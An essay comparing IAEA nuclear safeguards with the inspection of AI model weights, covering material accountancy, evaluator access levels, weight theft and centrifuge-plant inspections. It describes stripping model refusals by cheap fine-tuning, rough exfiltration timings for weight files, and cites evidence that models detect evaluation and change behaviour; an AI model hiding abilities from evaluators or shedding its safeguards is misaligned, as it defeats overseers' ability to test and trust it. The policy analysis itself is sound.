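# Inspecting AI model weights that are both a trade secret and a hazard

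## What nuclear inspectors measure, and what model weights are

Verification means checking that someone has kept a promise without relying on their word. In nuclear affairs, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, does this. Its inspectors visit reactors, fuel factories and storage sites to confirm that uranium and plutonium meant for peaceful use have not gone into weapons. These checks are called safeguards, and nearly every country accepts them in some form. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025.

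AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Politicians, company leaders and technologists have discussed an "IAEA for AI" at length, as Krawec recounts in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026). Critics have often dismissed the idea, mostly because the technology, the means of enforcement and the role of states differ between the two fields. Any inspection involves a host, which is the state, plant operator or AI developer being inspected, and an inspector, who has to reach an independent conclusion. A nuclear host's trade secrets lie mostly in its machines, while the inspector cares about the material passing through them. AI presents a more basic difficulty because a developer's most valuable secret, the file of numbers that makes up the model's weights, is also what makes a dangerous model dangerous.

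### What the safeguards agreement allows

Most safeguards agreements follow a template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Its 116 paragraphs set out what a state without nuclear weapons agrees to when it joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many of them limit what inspectors may do.

Under paragraphs 1 and 2, the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and the IAEA has the right and the duty to apply them, in both cases "for the exclusive purpose of verifying that such material is not diverted" to nuclear explosives. Because that purpose is exclusive, an inspector has no grounds to ask how cheaply a plant runs or who designed its pumps, unless the answer bears on where the material went.

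Paragraph 5 requires the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect any commercial or industrial secrets it comes across. It may not pass on what it learns to any other state, organisation or person, but it may share the information with its Board of Governors and the staff who need it for their work. The Board may publish summaries if the states concerned agree. These rules govern inspectors' conduct, so an inspector may well learn a secret but must then keep it.

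Under paragraph 8, the IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs for its task. If a state regards some design information as particularly sensitive, it can ask the agency's staff to read it on the state's own premises, so that the documents never go to the agency. The duty of secrecy and the rule of minimum information both predate 1972 and appear in a safeguards system from the 1960s, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints.

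Paragraph 6 favours instruments at "certain strategic points" along the flow of material, and paragraph 76 limits inspectors on routine visits to those points and the records. Inspectors choose the points while studying the facility's layout, and together the points must provide everything the inspectors need.

A plant's accounts cover "material balance areas", zones for which the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. Under paragraph 46, if a production step involves commercially sensitive information, the state may ask for a special area around that step alone. The inspector then measures what enters and leaves the area without inspecting the step itself.

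Under paragraph 30, the technical conclusion of all this is a statement, for each area, "of the amount of material unaccounted for over a specific period", together with the limits of its accuracy. The statement gives a number of kilograms with a margin of error and does not describe any machine.

### Working out what is missing

The method behind that number, material accountancy, resembles a shop's stocktake:

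**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock**

The first three terms give the stock that the books say should be there. The last is the stock that people actually find.

A hypothetical factory makes reactor fuel from highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The factory starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium-235, receives another 200 kg and ships 190 kg, so its books show 1,010 kg. The measured total at the end of the year is 1,007 kg.

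**1,000 + 200 − 190 − 1,007 = 3 kg**

Suppose a uranium fuel factory with a stock of 1,000 kg finds 3 kg missing from its accounts. A plant that handles loose material such as powder or gas can show such a gap without any theft, because every measurement carries some error and the accounts never balance exactly after processing. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA gives 0.3 percent as the standard uncertainty for a uranium fuel factory's material balance, which is 3 kg for this stock. The gap is therefore one standard error, and a factory with no theft would show a shortfall or surplus at least that large about one year in three. Statisticians usually set the alarm threshold at two to three standard errors, here 6 to 9 kg.

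The other measure is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material with which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235, so the missing 3 kg is about an eighth of a significant quantity.

The 25 kg figure is a contested convention. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that a significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a bomb, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg. The threshold also determines the inspectors' workload. Moore estimates that if the IAEA halved its plutonium threshold, it would have to inspect about twice as often.

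Measurement error also grows with the size of the factory. At the same precision, a factory holding 10,000 kg would have a standard error of 30 kg, which is more than the significant quantity. A thief could then take material gradually without the loss being distinguishable from measurement error, which the IAEA glossary lists as "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). Seals and cameras, described in paragraph 29 as a complement to the accounts, help to compensate for this weakness.

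Measuring nuclear material is manual work. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014), a set of teaching slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes the routine at a plant that raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. The uranium arrives and leaves in cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. Inspectors weigh a cylinder to within about 1 to 5 kg, using either their own equipment or the operator's scales, which they first test with a reference weight. A portable instrument measures the enrichment with an error of 5 to 25 percent, and laboratory analysis of a sample reduces the error to between 0.1 and 0.5 percent. The inspectors also audit the records, and once a year they verify a full stocktake.

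Uranium makes up 67.6 percent of the compound by weight, so a cylinder holding 2,500 kg of the compound contains about 1,690 kg of uranium. At 4 percent enrichment, about 68 kg of that is uranium-235. If the scale is off by 5 kg, the uranium-235 estimate changes by little more than 0.1 kg. If the laboratory's reading is off by half a percent of its value, the estimate changes by about 0.3 kg.

Inspectors need some design information, but they never need to know how fast a centrifuge spins or what its rotor contains. Under paragraph 43, the state describes the general layout of the important equipment and the form, location and flow of the material, something like a floor plan with the uranium's route marked on it. Inspectors can use this description to see where to measure, but it doesn't cover the inside of the machine.

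The accounts, though, cover only the material that the host has declared. An operator could feed undeclared uranium through the plant or enrich beyond the declared level, and inspectors looking for either may need to enter the halls where the secret centrifuges stand.

They also depend on physical access. Before the US and Israeli attacks on Iran, the IAEA estimated that the country had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, as Kelly reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). If all of it were at 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Iran had not told the agency how much survived the attacks, or where it was. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2026 that the first goal of any visit would be to check whether the IAEA's seals were intact and whether any material was missing.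 In September the agency had still been unable to verify the programme for over a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*, so it had no measured closing stock to subtract in the formula.

Krawec looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. The counterpart to the itemised stock list, on which the accounts are based, was an inventory of a data centre's hardware, including chips, memory, networking gear and cooling systems. Krawec rated its feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand such a list. Still, hardware is a natural choice because a chip is a physical object in a particular place that an inspector can count, whereas weights are harder to fit into the scheme.

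### What weights are

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next "token", which is a word or piece of a word. It converts the text so far into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and ends with a score for every possible next token. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by.

A single unit of such a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −1, it computes 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. If the second weight were 0.1, the same inputs would give 1.3. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, arranged in layers, and the results of one layer become the inputs of the next. A comparatively short program sets the order of the operations, but nearly everything that distinguishes a capable model from a useless one with the same layout is in the weights.

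Software sets these numbers through training, starting from random values. It has the model predict the next token in a piece of text, compares the prediction with the real token, and calculates for each weight which way a small change would have reduced the error, and by how much. These results together are called the gradient. The software uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly, then repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Later rounds teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The weights stay fixed after training ends.

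To run the model, its operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips. A large model usually needs many of them. For each new token, the chips process the text through the model's layers. The intermediate results, called activations, exist only while the chips are working. The program converts the final scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Customers send and receive text, and the weights remain in the data centre.

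They are compact, however. A trillion weights at two bytes each come to two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

People mostly have to run a model to find out what it can do, such as whether it could help someone make a virus more dangerous. A laboratory can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, but no comparable instrument can determine a model's capabilities from its weights file.

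### Testing for dangerous abilities

An evaluation for dangerous capabilities tests whether a model can do particular harmful things, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Evaluators write tasks that stand in for the real harm, run the model on each task many times because its answers vary, and grade the results.

Asking a model a plain list of questions would mostly test its safeguards, because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. To measure the model's underlying capabilities, an evaluator has to get past both. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to do this. The developer can supply a version of the model without the refusal training, or switch off the filters. It can also let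 evaluators read the model's written reasoning, which helps to tell a refusal from a real inability. The software around the model also affects the results, since the same weights can do better with well-made tools.

Unlike a measurement in kilograms, such a test is conclusive only when the model succeeds, which shows that it can do the task. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have found the way to bring it out. When a model's success rate is one in 1,000, a run of 100 attempts will include no successes about nine times in ten, and a determined attacker can try more than 100 times.

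The length of an evaluation matters, and outside evaluators often get little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, they should have at least 20 business days for most models. Charnock and colleagues report that those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week.

### Query-only access and inside access

How much an evaluator can learn also depends on the access the developer allows. With query-only access, which the technical literature calls black-box access, an inspector sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, as a customer does, but cannot see the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this much access, because it produces concrete evidence about the system and works regardless of the system's internal design.

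An inspector has inside access if they can read the model's activations, retrain it or compute on its weights in some other way, whether or not they hold a copy of the weights. For example, a model might refuse every question about nerve agents, but explain the synthesis correctly after an inspector briefly retrains it on examples of compliant answers that contain no chemistry. The knowledge must have been in the weights before the retraining.

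Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, worked out which techniques each form of access permits. The main ones, in simplified form:

| What the inspector wants to do | Query-only access | Inside access, copying impossible | Inside access, copying possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run test questions and try by hand to defeat the refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
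| Use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures | No | Yes | Yes |
| Study or alter the activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retrain the model to bring out dormant abilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copy the weights | No | No | Yes |

The third column is what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, in which the inspector can indirectly run any process on the model but cannot copy the weights. In principle, this allows every test in the table, but the definition assumes that copying is impossible, and a real arrangement would have to prevent it. Charnock and colleagues caution that activations and gradients can help an outsider reconstruct parts of a model, although they think keeping the weights on the developer's servers reduces the risk.

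A nuclear inspector can reliably measure nuclear material in kilograms while the design of the host's machines stays secret. Can an AI inspector determine just as reliably what a model is able to do, without gaining the means to take the model?

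## The argument that inspecting weights gives away what inspection protects

One answer is that no inspector can, because examining a model amounts to acquiring it. The argument for that answer has four premises:

1. Nuclear inspection can respect trade secrets because the property that inspectors verify, the quantity of material, is separable from the host's know-how.
2. The property to verify in an AI model is what it can and will do, which depends on the weights.
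3. The weights are the developer's secret, and whoever copies them gains the hazard.
4. Whoever can examine the weights can copy them.

Therefore inspection spreads what it is supposed to contain.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If an external measurement indicated a model's danger as well as kilograms of uranium-235 indicate a stockpile's, premise 2 would fail and nobody would have to look at the weights. If inspectors could examine weights on equipment that made copying impossible, premise 4 would fail. Premises 2 and 3 come first because they concern the models themselves. The nuclear cases, centrifuge plants and warheads, then test premise 1, and the designs for inspecting a model test premise 4.

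Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, express the underlying conflict in set notation. Call the information that a developer wants to keep from an evaluator P, and the information that the evaluator needs R. There is a privacy problem whenever the two sets overlap:

**P ∩ R ≠ ∅**

At a uranium plant, P contains the design of the centrifuge rotor and R contains the weight and enrichment of the cylinders, so the overlap is small. For a commercial AI model, Bucknall and colleagues include in P the weights, architecture (the model's internal layout), training methods, training data and details of the safeguards. They include in R the model's internals, a version without safeguards, some of the training data and some facts about architecture and training. Much of what the evaluator needs is therefore on the developer's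 private list. They add that few evaluations would need everything in R, so the overlap depends on the evaluator's question.

The argument also has a gap between premise 4 and the conclusion. An inspector who can copy the weights may never do so, and the IAEA's staff already learn secrets that they have to keep. But even an honest inspector with a copy gives thieves another target. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation holding the weights has a 2 percent chance of having them stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The risk is 2 percent if only the developer holds them, but if four inspecting bodies also hold copies, the chance of at least one theft rises to 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent.

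Baker (2023) is more hopeful. After reviewing decades of nuclear treaties in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker concluded that enough preparation would reduce the secrecy problems of AI verification to ones that states have managed before. Nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. States also tolerated inspectors working close to sensitive information. But Baker was considering rules on training large models, checked through mechanisms built into the chips, and the preparation includes developing ways to inspect those chips without exposing what they process. Baker's optimism depends on premise 4 turning out to be false.

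### How much the weights decide

Premise 2 is correct that the weights matter, but a model's abilities also depend on the software around it, any further training and the number of chips available to run it.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that several ways of improving a finished model are cheap and simple enough for small teams, or even individuals, to use on models that anyone can download. One is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. Another is scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

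Chips matter because a user with more of them can make more attempts at a task. A model that solves a certain task in 5 percent of attempts has about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Someone with enough chips for 50 attempts, and a way to recognise a correct answer, has a much more capable system than someone with enough for only one, although the weights are identical.

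Fine-tuning can also undo a model's refusals cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten adversarial examples compromised a model's safety training for less than $0.20. The attack worked on Llama-2, whose weights Meta had published, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its own service. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise found that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards within minutes.

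Premise 2 therefore needs a correction. An inspector has to estimate what the weights could do after any improvements a plausible attacker could afford, and that estimate will go out of date as people invent better tools. By contrast, a cylinder holding 68 kg of uranium-235 still holds 68 kg after someone designs a faster centrifuge. The correction makes the inspector's position worse in one respect, because testing the effects of further training requires inside access, while testing the model as sold does not.

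It is harder still to establish what a model *will* do. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points to evidence that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and argues that full access to the weights and training logs does not solve the problem. If that is right, an inspector given everything might still not get a reliable answer. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with nuclear verification, which relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards. The nearest thing in AI is interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a network do, and they judge that it cannot yet produce evidence that experts in the field would all accept.

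The weights are necessary for a model's dangerous abilities, and an inspector who wants a thorough test has good reason to ask for deep access to them. But access alone isn't enough to measure those abilities, and that would be true even if developers had no secrets.

### Training know-how is a different secret

Developers guard much more than the weights, which Premise 3 treats as *the* secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, including new architectures, training recipes and ways to clean data. They exclude the weights from the term and analyse the two separately. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that developers often treat architecture itself as highly sensitive intellectual property.

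Weights and insights need different protection. A developer can keep its weights on a small number of servers, and the second of RAND's five security levels already rules out storing them on laptops. Insights are also found in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. RAND consulted 20 experts for the 2026 report, and participants in its workshop said that some of the field's most important ideas were short enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. One example was the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

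Stolen weights give a thief what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "immediate, deployable capability". A stolen training method provides no working model, but someone with chips, data and skilled engineers can use it to build several generations of models. In language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years behind the leader's needs about eight times as many chips for the same result.

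Training know-how resembles a centrifuge design. It is valuable and can help someone produce dangerous material, but it isn't the material, and an inspector can do much of the work without seeing it. If it were the only secret, AI inspection would be fairly similar to nuclear inspection. The weights are the difficult case because someone who takes them can use them without further research or training.

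In practice the two overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them. An inspector who obtained the file might therefore also learn part of how the model was made. An inspector who spent weeks in a developer's offices could pick up plenty of know-how without accessing the file.

### What a thief still needs

The second half of premise 3, that whoever copies the weights gains the hazard, leaves out the hardware needed to run them. Weights on a portable drive do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable chips.

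*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) named only two things that a thief with the weights would still need: the architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal, and the computing power to run the model. Running a model is very cheap compared with training one. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would cost less than $5. These prices are old, but the gap between them explains why theft is attractive, because a thief can run the model without paying to train it.

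Running a model also takes few chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes 1 terabyte of memory. If each chip has 100 gigabytes, ten chips can hold the weights, and the activations need some extra room. A company, a university, or a criminal group with rented hardware could manage that. Smaller models need much less, and Gomes describes free software that runs compressed versions on consumer machines.

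Hardware does limit the scale of the harm. One copy on ten or so chips may be enough to help plan a single attack, but thousands of copies working at once on different computer networks would require a large data centre. This is one reason some proposals involve counting chips rather than inspecting weights. However, chips can also escape controls. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

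Premise 3 is therefore true for thieves who can obtain a small cluster of chips, as any government and most serious criminal organisations can. For a lone individual, it is true of small models but doubtful for the largest.

### Why a copied file leaves no shortage

Diversion, the offence that nuclear safeguards are designed to catch, removes something. If an operator with 1,000 kg of uranium-235 secretly takes 25 kg, and nothing else enters or leaves, the accounts show it:

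**1,000 + 0 − 0 − 975 = 25 kg missing**

Now suppose that a developer has one weights file and an employee copies it. The developer's stock is the same afterwards:

**1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0 files missing**

Copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing, even though the count has none of the measurement error that complicates accounting at a uranium factory. Files also lack the relative rarity and radiation that, as Baker notes, make uranium and plutonium unusually easy to track.

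The size of a weight file doesn't show how dangerous the model is. A model takes up the same space before training, when its weights are random, as it does afterwards. Retraining a model to stop refusing dangerous requests need not change the file's size at all. If each weight is stored in one byte instead of two, the file shrinks by half, but the model usually keeps most of its abilities. Fifty kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium is two significant quantities, whereas a 2-terabyte model may be more dangerous than a 1-terabyte model, equally dangerous or harmless.

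Supporters of the nuclear analogy mostly accept this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training a model to enriching uranium, and AI chips to centrifuges, but concedes that nuclear proliferation has "no obvious parallels" to the release of model weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) responds to the objection that AI is intangible software by saying that this may be true of the trained model, but developing it takes hugely expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. That is a good reason to monitor data centres, but it doesn't solve the problem of inspecting the finished weights.

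In nuclear safeguards, seals and cameras complement the accounts. For weights there are no useful accounts to complement, so protection depends entirely on keeping the file where it is. The arithmetic of moving it is not encouraging. A trillion one-byte weights make 1 terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit, or a billion bits, per second:

**8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours**

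AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) calls such copying trivial for anyone with "unthrottled access". If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, though, the same transfer takes more than nine days, which gives security staff a chance to notice. RAND also counts the large size of the files as an advantage for the defender. But a commercial model has to stay online to answer customers, so the developer can't close the connection completely, and an insider with a portable drive may not need the network at all.

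The other option is to restrict where the weights can be kept. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how a treaty body might monitor every use of a particular model and finds the task difficult. The approach it considers most promising is to keep the weights in a few monitored locations, with security strong enough to stop the developer's own insiders. Giving each inspector a copy would instead put the weights in more places, each harder to secure.

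A leak is also permanent, because someone who recovers a stolen weights file can't know whether other copies exist. Inspectors who find stolen uranium, by contrast, can reseal it and check its weight against the amount missing. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered.

### When the weights are public

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These "open-weight" models are the limiting case of the argument, because their weights are already public and an inspection cannot leak them. Anyone with the time and chips can read the activations, compute the gradients or retrain the model.

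The hazard remains when models are open. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, acknowledges that openness lets countries without large data centres adapt a model to their own needs, but also lets users strip out its safeguards. By 2025, the sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many of them modified versions of others.

Publication also takes away the developer's ability to intervene, because nobody can switch off a model whose weights are already on thousands of private machines. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a developer switching off models that it kept on its own servers. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models available to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check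 every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

Open-weight models help to separate two difficulties in the argument, the risk of leaks and the lack of an instrument for measuring danger. Publishing the weights removes only the first. Researchers with a complete copy still depend on tests that can miss an ability. Before release, an inspector who discovers that a model can help design a weapon may persuade the developer to keep it private, but after release the discovery can only help others prepare. Inspection is therefore most useful while the weights are still secret, when it also risks a leak.

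Gomes argues that restricting access can make matters worse by driving users to foreign providers or unsupervised tools. The evidence includes chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people get around restrictions, but not that keeping the most dangerous weights closed leads to more serious misuse.

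### Who the secrecy protects

A developer wants to keep its weights secret because they are very expensive to produce and competitors want them. The public has an interest in preventing their theft because of what a thief could do with them. RAND distinguishes between these motives and observes that the commercial one has always existed, while the public one has grown with the risks.

Commercial interest and public safety are usually both reasons to keep weights secret, but they can conflict. A company may decide that publishing its weights is good business, even if the public would be safer if they stayed secret. Another may cite the risk of theft to turn away an inspector whose findings would only embarrass it.

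A confidentiality agreement protects a commercial secret reasonably well, because a developer can sue a rival that misuses the secret and claim damages. But damages are of little use once a hostile government or a criminal group has the weights. The IAEA's rule that inspectors may learn a secret but must keep it therefore suits the commercial interest much better than the public one.

Illinois has written both interests into law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's AI safety bill on July 6, 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini reported. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenues above $500 million, including affiliates, that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 1, 2028, each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among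 other things, how it secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by outsiders or its own staff. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The Act sets no minimum level of security, so a company largely chooses the standard it must meet. The security duty covers only "unreleased" weights, not those a developer has published. A developer must report the theft of weights to the state as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so it would not have to report a stolen copy that a thief held for months without using.

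The Act lists trade secrets separately from public safety and national security, both as grounds for redacting published documents and in its rules for auditors. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California and New York have similar laws, but only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. The auditor must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require that the work be done on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. Since the audit concerns compliance with the Act, an auditor can probably do most of it from documents and interviews, without testing the weights.

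## Centrifuge plants: inspecting a facility whose machines are secret

The argument's first premise, that inspectors can measure nuclear material without learning how the host's machines work, is true of a yard full of uranium cylinders but less true of the room where the enrichment happens. Governments and the IAEA argued for more than a decade about how far inspectors could go into that room.

A gas centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. Molecules containing uranium-238 are slightly heavier, so they drift towards the wall and leave the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many of them with pipes into a "cascade", which passes the richer gas from stage to stage. They house the cascades in large halls.

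### A trade secret that can also spread weapons

A company with a better rotor or bearing can enrich uranium more cheaply than its rivals, so it has a commercial reason to hide the design. A government that obtains the design can also use it to build a secret plant. Boyer notes that centrifuges are only 1 to 3 metres tall and that a centrifuge plant uses about one-fiftieth of the electricity of an older gaseous diffusion plant. A centrifuge plant also gives off less waste heat and is harder to find.

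The best-known leak began in the Netherlands in the 1970s at Urenco, a British, West German and Dutch enrichment consortium. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge meant for Urenco's plant at Almelo, according to NonPro Archive's *Part 1* (2021). Khan also had access to the production area, where people saw him carrying a writing pad. In 2004 he admitted supplying enrichment technology and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea, as Squassoni and Fite recount in *Brazil as Litmus Test*.

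After a case like Khan's, a host could in good faith refuse to show its centrifuges to a multinational inspectorate, even though Khan himself was not an inspector. The inspectors' duty to keep commercial secrets would do little to reassure a host worried that one of them might take a design home to a weapons programme.

### How the accounts can balance while a plant makes weapons material

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in "separative work", expressed in kilograms or tonnes. By Boyer's figures, it takes about 5.4 tonnes of separative work to turn natural uranium into one significant quantity (25 kg of uranium-235) at 90 percent enrichment. It also takes about 9 tonnes of natural uranium hexafluoride, less than one large feed cylinder holds. A commercial plant that can perform 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year could do this with about half a percent of its annual capacity.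 If the operator used the whole plant, it would take about two days, plus the time to rearrange the pipes.

Suppose the operator brings in one unrecorded cylinder, runs the gas through a few rearranged cascades and draws off the product inside the hall. The product, about 41 kg of uranium hexafluoride, would fit into two of the small cylinders designed for highly enriched uranium. Inspectors who stayed outside could weigh every declared cylinder and find that the accounts balanced. A special accounting area around the secret step wouldn't help, because the smuggled uranium was never in the accounts.

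The problem came up early at Almelo. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from the US national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors arrived at the plant, asked to enter and were refused. The official says that staying outside was fine but gave no assurance that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it further.

### Six technology holders negotiate

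In November 1980 the countries that had centrifuge technology began working with inspectors on how to inspect plants whose machines were secret. The Hexapartite Safeguards Project brought together the United States, Japan, Australia, the three Urenco countries, the IAEA and Euratom, which ran the European Community's own nuclear inspections. The project lasted until March 1983.

The United States contributed a study of a plant it was planning at Portsmouth, Ohio. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and purposes, kept 84, and reduced those to ten candidate strategies. These ranged from having inspectors carry radiation detectors around the cascade floor every week or month to placing detectors on the roof or behind ports in the walls, which would monitor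 the hall with little or no need for anyone to go in.

The study found that the cascade floor offered most of the information relevant to safeguards, but that visits there also risked exposing the most technology. Bucknall and colleagues describe the same overlap in AI between what the host wants to hide and what the inspector needs to know. The study also considered having a plant employee carry a camera around the hall for the inspector, but rejected the idea because an operator who controlled the equipment could misrepresent where it was or what it was filming.

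The governments also disagreed among themselves. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reconstructs the talks from released American, British and German documents. In the first year, the three Urenco partners struggled to agree on a common position and sometimes failed. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would act on a threat to make a separate agreement with the inspectors for Almelo, against their partners' positions. Walker acknowledges the argument that the partnership slowed the search for a workable system at Almelo, but is more persuaded that joint ownership with limited access was better for non-proliferation than anything the Dutch would have negotiated alone.

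The project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access". *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) reports that the participants considered this the best solution for commercial plants in countries that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors would do most of their work outside the cascade halls, where they could check the accounts, but could also enter the halls at times the operator could not predict.

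### Two hours' notice

The operator must let inspectors into the cascade hall within two hours of a request. The project expected 4 to 12 such visits a year at plants with a capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, on top of 12 to 15 routine visits to the rest of the site (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006, *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*). Inspectors may ask to enter during a routine inspection or arrive unannounced. The operator protects proprietary information through procedures negotiated beforehand.

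The number of visits matters because a cheating operator could put the pipes back afterwards. If an illegal arrangement stays in place for 30 days and inspectors make 12 visits at random times during the year, the chance that at least one visit falls within those 30 days is:

**1 − (1 − 30/365)¹² ≈ 64 percent**

With four visits, the chance of detection is only about 29 percent. The IAEA aims to detect the production of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium within a month and with "high confidence", so visual checks at this rate can't be enough on their own.

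Two hours gives the operator time to cover sensitive equipment. It would also be enough to wheel away a small cylinder, though restoring a rearranged cascade in that time would be harder.

### What inspectors look for in the hall

Inside the cascade hall, inspectors mainly examine the piping. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes them looking for unreported equipment that could feed gas into the cascades or draw it off, and for cascades connected in series so that one enriches the product of another. They compare what they see with albums of reference photographs. Because the photographs are sensitive, the albums normally stay at the plant in an enclosure that both the national authorities and the IAEA have sealed, so neither can open it without the other noticing.

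The casings normally hide the rotors and bearings, which inspectors don't need to see. Durst and colleagues advise designers to label and colour-code the pipes between machines so inspectors can follow them easily. The operator may also hide instrument displays that would reveal the plant's operating conditions. The IAEA suggests fixed inspection routes that keep proprietary equipment out of sight but let inspectors see the necessary pipes. It reserves curtains and covers for cases where restricting access to a location would not protect the secret.

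The gas gives off gamma rays that pass through the pipe wall. Swindle (1985), in *Application of the Limited Frequency-Unannounced Access Strategy Measurement Technology*, described a portable method for checking whether the gas in a pipe is above 20 percent enrichment, the threshold for highly enriched uranium. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*, the Hexapartite participants had asked for this kind of "go/no-go" test. It lets an inspector answer the most important question without measuring how well the centrifuges perform.

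The IAEA later added swipe sampling, which it has used in cascade halls since 1996. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth, and a laboratory analyses the uranium particles the cloth picks up. Small amounts of uranium hexafluoride gas escape from equipment, react with moisture in the air and settle as dust. The proportions of uranium isotopes in the dust show how highly the gas was enriched.

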